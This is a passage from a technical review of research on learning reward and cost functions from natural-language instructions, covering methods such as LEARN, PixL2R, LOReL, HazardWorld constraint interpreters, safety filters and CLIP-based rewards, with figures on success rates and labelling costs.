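The demonstrations may have encouraged the mistaken reward for arriving with the cup still in hand, because a demonstrator has to reach the bathroom before putting the cup down there. Fu and colleagues blame this error for lower success on deliveries than on simple navigation. In unfamiliar houses, the success rate was 32.1% for deliveries and 39.4% for navigation. But on new tasks in the same houses, it was higher for deliveries, at 56.7% compared with 47.8%, so the error cannot explain all of the results.

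### Why the reward failed with a different learner

When DQN replaced the exact planner, LC-RL's success rate fell to between 8% and 15%. Sparse rewards were part of the problem, and they also hurt the network fitted to the true rewards. Reward shaping restored most of that network's performance, but LC-RL's success rate stayed below 15%, so something about the inferred reward itself made it harder to learn from.

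Fu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the inferred rewards, which had small, meaningless variations from one square to the next. Suppose a hallway square wrongly gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the goal gives 10. An exact planner goes to the goal, since 30 steps in the hallway would total at most 3. A trial-and-error learner that has never reached the goal has received only the hallway reward, so it stays there. The gradient does little to remove such errors, because they hardly affect the exact planner's behavior.

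The same weakness has since appeared in rewards learned from human-style comparisons. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside an agent, then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more practice during reward learning improved its performance but made the new agents worse. The researchers suggest that the comparisons came to include mostly good running, so the reward model had little information about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. Testing a reward only on the agent trained alongside it can therefore miss serious faults.

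Later results are better, but not uniformly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents trained on rewards corrected with feedback could reach near-optimal performance in three simulated environments. In one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for much longer than the original had.

### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

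Both groups learned rewards partly because they expected rewards to transfer to new environments better than policies would. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this argument to Stuart Russell. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the reward model as representing what to do and the policy as representing how to do it.

They tested this by making red squares immovable after training. Most instructions were still possible, but some of the agent's usual solutions no longer worked, and its success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and let the agent practise with it. Success rose to 69.3% without any new examples, though this recovered only about a third of the loss. A copied policy can't improve this way because it contains no measure of success.

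Fu and colleagues' results look stronger, at 36.4% for LC-RL against 8.5% for the copied policy, but only LC-RL used the exact planner. With DQN and no shaping instead, LC-RL reached 8.0%, no better than copying. The experiment supports transferring rewards when the agent can plan well in the new environment, but provides little evidence about other cases.

Gleave and Toyer also note a theoretical objection, which is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations and some of them disagree about states the demonstrator never visited. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from a simple grid world, where a network closely matched the true reward on the training data but had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, that rule would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

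*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the demonstrator, a reward inferred under one set of environment dynamics can have the wrong optimal policy under another. More varied demonstrations can solve this problem. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two experts with the same reward can be enough if their environments respond differently enough to actions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the number of demonstrations by choosing the environments in which to collect them. LC-RL's many training houses provided some of this variety, but a network can still make mistakes in a room unlike any in its training data.

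Later policies have transferred much better than the 8.5% result suggested. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained an instruction-following robot policy mainly by imitation, and it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The training included about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in its first phase came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. The copied policy in the 2019 experiment was trained on only about a thousand tasks in simulated houses, and this narrow data probably explains much of its failure. The better argument for a learned reward is that an agent can use it to keep improving.

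### Instructions without human speakers

Neither group collected instructions from people. AGILE's came from a formal grammar, and "put a red circle above a blue square" actually reached the network as

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE))).

The main version of AGILE used the brackets to assemble a network with one module for each word, so it did not have to infer the structure of the sentence. A version that processed the same string as a plain sequence still succeeded 97.5% of the time. LC-RL's instructions looked more like English, but they all followed the patterns "go to X" and "move X to Y".

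The networks needed 100,000 goal examples and ten demonstrations per task when every speaker used the same words in the same order. These figures don't measure how much data they would need for human language, because people use synonyms, leave things out and make mistakes. Each human sentence also takes time to write.

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, tried both methods on human-written directions, averaging 29 words, for moving through photographed buildings. In unfamiliar buildings, their adaptation of LC-RL succeeded 21.6% of the time, AGILE 25.3%, and a copied policy 30.0%, reversing the earlier order. One reason may be that LC-RL again had to work without its exact planner. Another may be that many of the directions described a route, such as going downstairs and past the living room, which a policy can follow step by step. Fu and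 colleagues had deliberately excluded such instructions.

Zhou and Small's own method, which also learned a reward, reached a success rate of 35.7%. They trained another network to describe routes in words, then used it to write new instructions for paths the agent had already taken. When the agent also practised in the new buildings for a million steps, with generated instructions and no further human help, its success rate rose to 49.1%.

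## 2019–2021: crowdsourced descriptions and the price of labels

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers began to train reward models on sentences written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched short videos of an agent and wrote sentences such as "go left and climb down the ladder". This work took no skill in programming or in steering a robot, but the sentences were much messier than the generated instructions used to train AGILE and LC-RL.

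### LEARN: comparing a sentence with a count of actions

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) used natural-language instructions to speed up learning in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. Their network, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), estimates whether an agent's actions fit an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

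LEARN represents behaviour as an action-frequency vector, which lists the share of time steps on which the agent took each of the game's 18 actions. If an agent moves left on six steps out of ten, jumps left on three and waits on one, the vector contains 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and fifteen zeros.

To make a training example, the program picks two moments in a clip, computes the vector for the steps between them and pairs it with the clip's description. The network should classify this pair as related. To make an unrelated pair, the program either swaps in a description from elsewhere in the data or keeps the description and generates a random vector. Swapping descriptions can produce a wrong label, because both clips may show the same action, such as a player climbing down a ladder.

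While the agent plays, LEARN computes the vector f for all its actions so far and returns two probabilities that add up to 1. Their difference is the potential,

φ(f) = p(related) − p(unrelated),

and the agent receives the shaping reward

R_lang = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and one action raises p(related) from 0.7 to 0.8, so that φ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194. This is the potential-based shaping formula of Ng, Harada and Russell, except that the potential depends on past actions instead of the state. Goyal and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds by treating the action counts as part of the state.

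The game separately gives the agent 1 point for reaching the goal position. If LEARN misinterprets a sentence, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the same. However, this still requires someone to program a test for the goal, because the instruction only hints at how to reach it.

To collect descriptions, the researchers cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 overlapping three-second clips. They asked workers what they would tell a friend to do in order to play as in the clip, so the answers took the form of instructions. Three people described each clip, producing about 8,100 descriptions. The researchers then reviewed each worker's six descriptions and discarded all six if they included a generic remark such as "Good game!" or were all nearly the same. This left 6,870 descriptions. Nobody checked whether these matched the clips, and they include "wait" and "ladder dwon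 and running this away".

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, with three new descriptions of each and 500,000 steps of training per agent. Agents with the language reward completed 1,529 successful episodes on average, compared with 903 for agents with only the goal reward. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, with no clear difference on the other three. These figures don't include the training the researchers did on the other 14 tasks to choose the strength of the language reward and the type of language network for each test task.

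LEARN's input contains actions but no objects, so it cannot distinguish moving towards a ladder from moving away from a skull. It also ignores the order of the actions. The researchers think it works anyway because most objects in the game can be used in only one way. On the task where LEARN slowed learning, one instruction was "Jump once then down". The reward for that instruction rose when the agent moved left, and hardly changed when it jumped. Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people describe all of these actions as "jump", which probably made the word hard to learn.

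Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that weak baselines explain much of the apparent success of language-based shaping. They give theoretical and experimental evidence that agents learn more slowly when they earn reward for behaviour that only partly matches an instruction. LEARN seems open to this objection, since an agent can jump and move left anywhere in the room without going near the skull.

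### PixL2R: adding the picture

In *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020), the same researchers replaced action counts with video. Their simulated robot arm, which presses buttons, turns a faucet and opens windows, moves continuously, so there is no fixed list of actions to count. The network takes a description and the ordered frames from three cameras, and returns a score between −1 and 1 that serves as the potential.

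With pictures, the network can connect "faucet" to an object, but it can also learn a shortcut. If training pairs a video of the arm pressing a button with a sentence about a window, and there is no window in the scene, the network could recognize the mismatch just by checking whether the named object is present. The researchers therefore used a mismatched sentence about another object in the same scene whenever there was one. If a faucet stands next to the button, the network has to identify which object the arm is handling to recognize that a sentence about the faucet is wrong.

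The network also has to score unfinished attempts, so its target for a correct pair rises from 0 to 1 as more of the video is shown, and its target for an incorrect pair falls from 0 to −1. Halfway through, the targets are 0.5 and −0.5. A mistake in the first few frames is therefore penalized only lightly, which makes sense because the arm may not yet have moved towards anything. A version that classified pairs as related or unrelated gave no statistically significant benefit.

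The dataset covered 13 tasks, each in 100 random arrangements of objects, but needed only 520 descriptions. Workers rarely mentioned anything except the object the arm was handling, so a description written for one arrangement could be reused for the other 99. With about 40 descriptions per task, this gives some 52,000 possible pairs of videos and descriptions. The researchers first tested each worker by asking which of four descriptions fitted a video. They also showed workers photographs of the real objects because the simulated ones were crude, but one worker still described a toaster as a "red box".

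The videos also took work to make. The researchers trained a separate agent with hand-written rewards in each of the 1,300 scenes, though they point out that human demonstrations would also have worked.

For the main test, Goyal and colleagues chose the 16 of 39 scenes where a hand-written dense reward had clearly worked better than a sparse one. Adding the language reward to the dense reward raised the average number of successful episodes from 79.4 to 126.9, and adding it to the sparse reward also helped. The gain across all 39 scenes would probably be smaller, because the researchers had left out scenes that seemed too easy or too hard for shaping to matter.

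The tasks required little language understanding. A version of the network that ignored word order did just as well, while one that ignored the order of the video frames lost the whole benefit. The dataset contained only 264 different words, and keywords such as "faucet" and "on" were usually enough to identify the task. The test scenes had new layouts and new sentences but the same 13 tasks. The researchers expect one trained network to serve many later tasks, which would spread the cost of the labels, but only if the objects and vocabulary are close to those in the training data.

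### LOReL: describing what a robot has already done

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained a robot without the programmed reward that LEARN and PixL2R both supplement. Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), starts from existing recordings. They used 3,000 episodes of a real robot arm at a desk with drawers, a cabinet, a stapler and some markers. The arm had been learning by trial and error for another project, so many of its movements were clumsy or aimless.

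Workers watched each episode and wrote a command for what the robot had achieved. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, under the guidelines they were to write something like "Grasp next to the marker". This labeling turns a failure at one task into a correct example of an easier one, without anyone having to demonstrate it.

The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, R(s₀, s, l), to estimate the probability that the change from the starting image s₀ to the current image s carries out the instruction l. It needs the starting image because one picture of a stapler cannot show that the stapler has moved. Positive examples pair an image from early in an episode with one from near the end. Negative examples use images from an episode with a different instruction, or a positive pair in reverse order. For "open the drawer", the reversed pair shows a drawer closing, so the classifier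 cannot succeed just by recognising a drawer.

To follow an instruction, the robot uses a second network that predicts how the scene will look after a series of movements. It samples 48 short sequences, scores their predicted results with the classifier, and repeats the search around the best sequences. It then carries out the best sequence it found and plans again. The robot needs no further training to follow a new instruction.

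The robot succeeded in 66% of trials across five instructions, ranging from 40% for opening the right drawer to 90% for opening the left one. The test was lenient, since any movement of the stapler counted as success and the drawers started slightly open. When the researchers left out the reversed images, the average success rate fell to 36%.

The labels also needed a lot of cleaning. Nair and colleagues collected 6,000 descriptions, two per episode, containing 1,699 different instructions. They then removed every episode for which workers had written that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. This left only 1,600 of the 3,000 episodes for training the reward. When the researchers kept all the episodes, success dropped to 26%.

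A pretrained language model helped LOReL learn more from the labels it still needed. LOReL converts each instruction into numbers with DistilBERT, a small model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers measured its effect in a simulation where a program had labelled 50,000 episodes of random movement. With DistilBERT, the robot succeeded 56% of the time on familiar instructions and 46% on rewordings by nine volunteers, such as "Spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". Without the pretraining, the figures were 40% and 21%. DistilBERT had presumably learned from its training text that "spin" is similar to "turn", so LOReL did not have to learn this from the robot data.

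In simulation, LOReL also did more than 25% better than a policy that imitated the recordings, which shows why the researchers wanted a reward instead of a copied policy. Imitating random movement mostly reproduces random movement, while a reward only needs to identify when something useful happened. However, like the earlier rewards based on a final state, LOReL cannot capture how a task is done, as in "close the drawer slowly".

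### What makes labels expensive

The cost of crowdsourced descriptions depends less on their number than on how many wordings, objects and kinds of failure they cover, and how many are usable.

Goyal's *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* measured the effect of wording with a model called LARVA. Its inputs are a demonstration of objects being rearranged on shelves and a sentence about how the new task differs, and it predicts the new goal. After training on 30,000 sentences generated from templates, LARVA succeeded on 97.3% of tasks described in template sentences, but only 51.0% of those described in sentences that people had reworded. Adding 750 human sentences to the training data raised success on the reworded descriptions to 65.7%, and adding 1,500 raised it to 73.3%. Another 1,500 made no difference. With 3,000 human sentences and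 no templates, success was only 29.3%. The model learned most of the task from the cheap template sentences and needed fairly few human ones to learn how people phrase things.

Poor sentences may explain part of that ceiling. In a small sample, Goyal judged about 15% of the human rewordings ambiguous or uninformative. One instruction was to move a block "from upper option to base left after the subsequent advance". At the ceiling, better filtering is likely to help more than buying more sentences.

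PixL2R could reuse a sentence for 100 arrangements of the same task, but an unfamiliar object would need new videos and descriptions. A pretrained language model helps less with new objects. DistilBERT can relate "nozzle" to "faucet", but it was trained only on text, so the reward model still has to learn what a faucet looks like.

It is also hard to give the network examples of failure. Pairing a behaviour with the wrong sentence shows it a different task, but an agent in training will mostly produce failed attempts at the right one. AGILE got its failures from the agent, though its best results took more than 100,000 goal examples. LOReL got them by paying people to describe clumsy behaviour, which is one reason so many of its labels were unusable.

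*RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $100 per hour of video for more detailed annotation. Annotators corrected a model's first draft, marking when each action in a robot video starts and ends, naming the skill and describing the action. The robot model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, which would cost over $10 million to annotate at that rate. Its developers considered manual annotation prohibitive at that scale.

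### Machine-written descriptions

For a time, researchers bought more human labels. Language Table, a robot dataset, has about 600,000 trajectories with crowdsourced descriptions. According to a review, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), the cost of this labeling has since led researchers to use vision-language models instead. One system, NILS, cuts long robot videos into segments and writes an instruction for each without human help. The review warns that vision-language models can miss fine details and describe things that did not happen.

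Some methods rely on more than video. In *Actions as Language* (2025), researchers gave Google's Gemini a written log of a robot's movements and explained which direction each number referred to. Gemini then divided the log into steps and described each one. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes two projects that use Gemini to write dialogues to go with robot actions, including some that clarify an ambiguous instruction.

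These descriptions can be worth the computing power needed to write them. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with detailed machine-written descriptions of existing recordings had higher success rates than policies trained without them, using similar amounts of computing power, including what was used to write the descriptions. That result concerns policies, though, and wrong descriptions may do more harm in a reward model, because an agent will seek out whatever the reward wrongly favours.

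Wei and colleagues checked annotations of 100 robot recordings and counted a recording as correct only if every action was properly described and timed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 46% right, at $3.51 per hour of video. A simpler program got 69% right for a tiny fraction of a cent. The program copies labels from a recording that a person has annotated to other recordings of the same task, using arm and gripper movements to find where each action begins.

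This greatly reduces the number of human labels, but a mistake in an original label spreads to every copy. In a quality check, 80.5% of the recordings were fully correct when the human annotations of a task agreed with one another, compared with 57.4% when they did not. The method also fails if the robot performs the steps in a different order, so the researchers excluded such tasks.

NVIDIA's FLORA uses human labels to train cheaper models. In *FLORA*, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) estimate that describing an hour of video costs $0.72 with FLORA and $88.49 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. FLORA also had a slightly higher average quality score on 50 recordings, 57.1% versus 53.7%. The cost estimate assumes each processor costs $10 per hour and leaves out the cost of training, including the human annotations.

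FLORA also includes a model that judges how well a robot is doing. Leng and colleagues tested it on 40 recordings in which people had marked each moment as normal, suboptimal or a failure. It found 53.3% of the failures, while none of the ten general-purpose models found more than 11.7%. GPT-6 Astra found none, although it was better than FLORA at ranking whole recordings by quality. FLORA also marked about 11% of normal moments as failures. Because the test contained 3,942 normal moments and only 300 failures, its false alarms outnumbered the failures it correctly identified by more than two to one. People are still needed to identify the moments when a robot goes wrong, although machines can now write most descriptions of what it does.

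The table compares the labels that these systems used and the new cases on which researchers tested them.

| System | Type of label | Number | Source | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN | Instruction for a three-second game clip | 6,870 after filtering | Crowd workers | New tasks in the same game; faster learning on 11 of 15 |
| PixL2R | Description of a robot video | 520 | Crowd workers | New layouts and sentences for the same 13 tasks |
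| LOReL, real robot | Command for what the robot achieved | 6,000, covering 3,000 episodes; 1,600 episodes kept | Crowd workers | Longer wordings of two commands; 12 successes in 20 trials |
| LOReL, simulation | Command for how objects moved | 50,000 episodes | Program | Volunteers' rewordings; 46% success |
| LARVA | Difference between two tasks | 30,000 template and 3,000 human sentences | Program and crowd workers | New pairs of tasks in human wording; 73.3% success |
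| RoboAtom | Skill, description and timing of each action | 6.88 million segments | Human annotations, extended by programs and models | Other recordings of the same task; 69% fully correct |

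## 2021–2026: instructions that set limits

Crowd workers labelled the data for LEARN and LOReL with sentences about what an agent should do. An instruction such as "Never step on the grass" instead limits how the agent may act in any task. The simplest way to enforce such a limit is to subtract points for each step on the grass, but the right penalty depends on the rest of the reward function.

### Penalties and limits

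Suppose the robot in the cup task can go around a lawn in 25 steps, for a return of about 7.8, or take a 10-step shortcut with one step on the grass, for about 9.0. With a penalty of 1 point for each step on the grass, the shortcut still returns 8.0, so the robot learns to take it. A penalty of 2 lowers the shortcut's return to 7.0, and the robot goes around. But if the owner doubles the delivery reward without changing the instruction, the robot goes back to crossing the grass, because the shortcut now returns 18.1 − 2 = 16.1 and the longer route only 15.6.

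Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that an enormous penalty can destabilise training or produce an agent that does not move. An untrained robot often wanders onto the grass, so at first it does best by standing still.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. It adds a cost function C(s, a), here 1 for each step on the grass and 0 otherwise, and a threshold d. If J_R(π) is a policy's average return and J_C(π) its average total cost, the problem is to

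maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

"Never" means that d is 0. A common solution uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a penalty that is adjusted during training to enforce the limit the designer sets. The agent maximises J_R − λJ_C. After each round, λ goes up if the average cost is above d and down if it is below, but it cannot fall below zero. Suppose λ starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 after each round in which the robot crosses the grass. At 1.5, the shortcut returns only 7.5, and the robot goes around. With the doubled reward, λ would rise to 3.

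However, the limit applies only to the average. With d = 0.1, a robot may step on the grass ten times in one trip if it avoids the grass on the next 99. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that limits on expected cost cannot guarantee that any single action is safe. These methods also enforce only stated limits, and people leave many unstated.

### HazardWorld: from a sentence to a map

Engineers had previously written the cost function and threshold for each constraint by hand. Yang and colleagues trained a network to derive both from a sentence. Their benchmark, HazardWorld, includes a grid where an agent collects a ball, a box and a key among patches of lava, water and grass. Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter a type of terrain, and relational constraints set a minimum distance from it. Sequential constraints forbid entering one type after the agent has touched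 another, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

To collect the sentences, the researchers gave crowd workers a picture of the grid and a rule, such as a limit of five visits to lava, and asked them to explain the rule to a friend, so they knew the correct meaning of each sentence before it was written. An undergraduate removed invalid answers such as "asdf", which left 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot. The whole benchmark cost about $1,500, or roughly 45 cents per sentence.

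The network, called the constraint interpreter, takes the sentence and the agent's view of the surrounding 7 × 7 squares. It produces an estimate of the threshold and a mask, which is a map of the view with a 1 in each forbidden square and a 0 elsewhere. If the sentence allows five steps on lava, the mask marks the lava and the threshold is 5. For sequential constraints, the interpreter also has a memory of where the agent has been, so water stays unmarked until the agent has walked on grass. A separate policy network receives the view, the mask, the threshold and how much of the threshold the agent has used.

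The researchers first trained the interpreter on trajectories from an agent that moved at random, with the correct masks and thresholds taken from the simulator. They then trained the policy with costs from the interpreter instead of the true costs.

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues changed the key's value from 3 to −3 and used sentences that were not in the training data. The policy trained on the new rewards without receiving true costs, while the interpreter stayed fixed. On the grid, this agent earned more reward and exceeded its thresholds less than an agent whose network combined the sentence and the view directly. Across the benchmark, the method earned up to 11 times the reward of the alternatives, with violations lower by a factor of up to 1.8. The factor of 11 is less impressive than it looks because the alternative network often failed to learn the new rewards.

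The agent had trained with only one constraint at a time, but it could also obey several at once when the researchers added the constraints' masks together. The test sentences described the same kinds of rules about the same objects as the training sentences, so the experiment tested the interpreter on new wordings but not on new hazards.

### Comparing the rule with a description

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for correct masks by comparing the constraint with a text description of each observation. GPT-3.5 condenses the constraint to what it forbids, and a program writes the descriptions. A small pretrained language model then converts both texts into vectors. If the vectors are similar enough, the step has a cost of 1; otherwise the cost is 0. GPT-3.5 processes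 only the constraint, at most once per episode, so the method doesn't query a large model at every step.

The researchers still used some labels to fine-tune the small model, training it on pairs of constraints marked according to whether both forbade the same thing. Ten rounds of 128 pairs each raised the share of violations it detected from 86.6% to 98.0%. About 90% of its alarms were correct.

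The trained agent broke its constraint an average of 3.2 times per episode on a map covered in lava except for one winding path, compared with 6.8 times without GPT-3.5's condensed version of the constraint. On some other tasks, agents trained this way committed fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the first group more cautious.

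The method relies on a program that describes the observations by filling in prewritten templates. Engineers no longer write a cost function for each constraint, but they still have to write code that recognises lava and labels it "lava". The method also evaluates each step separately, so it cannot count visits or track whether the agent has already walked on grass.

### Which steps led to the violation?

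*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addressed rules that depend on the whole trajectory, such as not driving after drinking. To create training data without crowd workers, the researchers had an agent move at random and used a program with templates to write constraints that its trajectories had violated. They designed more than 200 constraints, some of which require arithmetic. In one example, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die.

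One network converts the trajectory into a vector, and another does the same for the constraint. Training makes the two vectors similar only at the step where the trajectory violates the constraint. In a test, this method detected 98.2% of violations, and 80.8% of its alarms were correct.

Even a perfect detector gives the agent little to learn from. If the rule is "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the cost is zero until the agent steps on the grass, and then the episode ends. The agent gets no signal that touching the lava made the grass dangerous. Sparse costs create the same problem as sparse rewards.

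Dong and colleagues therefore trained a further network to spread the cost over the earlier steps. It predicts a total cost Ĉ from the constraint and a cost ĉₜ for each step t before the violation at step T. Training minimises

(ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_{T−1} − Ĉ)²,

so the individual costs add up to the total. Steps after which the trajectory's vector is more similar to the constraint's get more weight. In the lava example, the network gave relatively high costs to the steps on lava and small, rising costs to later steps towards the grass.

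The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents violated their constraint. The researchers used three training algorithms, and the first two rely on a Lagrange multiplier. "Grid" is a version of HazardWorld, and "robot" is a simulated navigation task.

| Task and algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost, not spread | Predicted cost, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61 | 56 | 28 |
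| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 35 | 19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35 | 29 | 11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41 | 23 | 10 |

An agent that ignored the constraints violated them in 88% of episodes on the grid and 32% with the robot. Spreading the cost helped in five of the six cases, usually by a wide margin, and the agents earned at least about as much reward as those trained on the true cost. But a violation rate of 28% is still high for the rule "please don't die".

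Spreading the penalty also changes the rule, because it now penalizes the agent for touching lava, which the instruction allows. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Dong and colleagues also used their trained networks in a new grid where a wall of lava with one gap separated the agent from its goal. Without further training of the cost predictor, agents violated the constraints about as often as agents trained on the true cost.

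### Learning from accepted and rejected trajectories

The templates worked because a program could recognise each violation. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, needed only a verdict on whether a trajectory, or its first part, was acceptable. Their network estimates the probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule, as a product with one factor pₜ per step:

P(no violation) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_{T−1}.

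The cost of a step is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the factor by which the step multiplies the probability. A step that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45 has a factor of 0.5 and a cost of about 0.69. A harmless step has a factor of 1 and a cost of 0. Because these costs add up, any constrained learning algorithm can use them. To aim for at least 90% acceptable trajectories, the researchers limited the average total cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

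On eight simulated tasks, the resulting agents kept their average true cost below the limit of 25, using between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled trajectories per task. Agents trained with a simpler estimator and 6,000 or 12,000 labels exceeded the limit on five of the eight. The simulator supplied all these labels. In a small additional test, a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a simulated runner fell, and Low and colleagues again found fewer violations with their method than with the alternatives.

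However, the network never processes the instruction. A person can apply any rule they understand, even one that is hard to program, but each new rule requires a new set of verdicts.

### Costs from pretrained models

A pretrained model can provide a cost without these labels. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The model is prompted to be "a little more conservative" and count some near misses as unsafe. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes deriving costs for language models from rules such as "Do not reveal private data".

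In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) applied CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, to driving. They added its scores for captions describing safe and dangerous situations to a learner with a Lagrange multiplier. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Part of the improvement may have come from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes in the hardest setting had no cost but very little reward with CLIP, compared with 5.2% without it.

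In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) later tested what such a score responds to. In a racing simulator, the score began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, which looked like a warning. But the fall was almost the same when the researchers negated the safe captions, and it reversed when they used captions about unrelated scenes. The score mainly measured whether the image looked like a car on a racetrack. Its insensitivity to negation is a serious weakness for instructions that set limits, because many of them depend on "not" or "never".

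### Checking each action

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, an alternative to training a policy to respect a limit on average. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to enforce different constraints stated as sentences, such as "avoid the milk box". For each proposed action, a network estimates how close the robot will come to violating the constraint, even if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the robot would come too close, the filter substitutes a safer action.

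On a task where a robot arm had to move a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% of trials to 46%, but it also cut task completion from 100% to 40%. The filter did respond to the sentence. When the researchers steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it 26% of the time if the sentence named the object and 74% if it did not. With objects not in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

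Tabbara and colleagues had hoped that a vision-language model could decide what counts as a violation. They tested eleven such models on 500 images, half of which showed that the robot had disturbed an object it should have avoided. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of these violations, and two recognised none. They therefore trained the filter with a hand-written formula, the distance to the named object minus a safety margin. This works for "avoid the milk box", but they point out that a fixed distance cannot capture violations such as spilling a liquid or putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

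## 2022–2026: scoring images and video against a sentence

Tetteh and Fleming could score driving without labelled examples because CLIP had already learned to match images from the web with their captions. Since 2022, researchers have used models of this kind to judge whether an agent has reached a goal. A person writes a sentence such as "a cup in a bathroom", and the model scores how well each camera image matches it. Researchers don't need the thousands of goal pictures that AGILE required, or the descriptions of robot videos that LOReL paid workers to write.

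### The angle between an image and a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts a sentence into a list of the same length. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, and those of mismatched pairs in different directions. If v is the embedding of the current image and g that of the sentence, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

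R(s) = (v · g) / (‖v‖ ‖g‖).

Here v · g multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sentence stays the same throughout training, so the program embeds it only once.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The cosine also depends on irrelevant features of the image, such as the background, so they proposed a correction that uses a second, baseline sentence, here just "a humanoid robot". Let b be its embedding, scale all the embeddings to length 1, and let p be the point closest to v on the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

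R(s) = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)v − g‖²,

where α sets the strength of the correction. If α is 0, this is the plain cosine. If α is 1, images differ in reward only by how far they lie along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.8, −0.6, 0), so only the second number relates to kneeling. An image of a kneeling robot against an odd background might have the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), and an image of a standing robot (1, 0, 0). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with g, so the plain reward is the same for both. With α = 0.5, the kneeling image scores about 0.94 and the standing one about 0.82. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

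The plain cosine was enough for five of the eight poses they tried. The robot learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, and succeeded in every trial of each. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the trials, counting one as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The researchers suspect that crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to stand on one leg.

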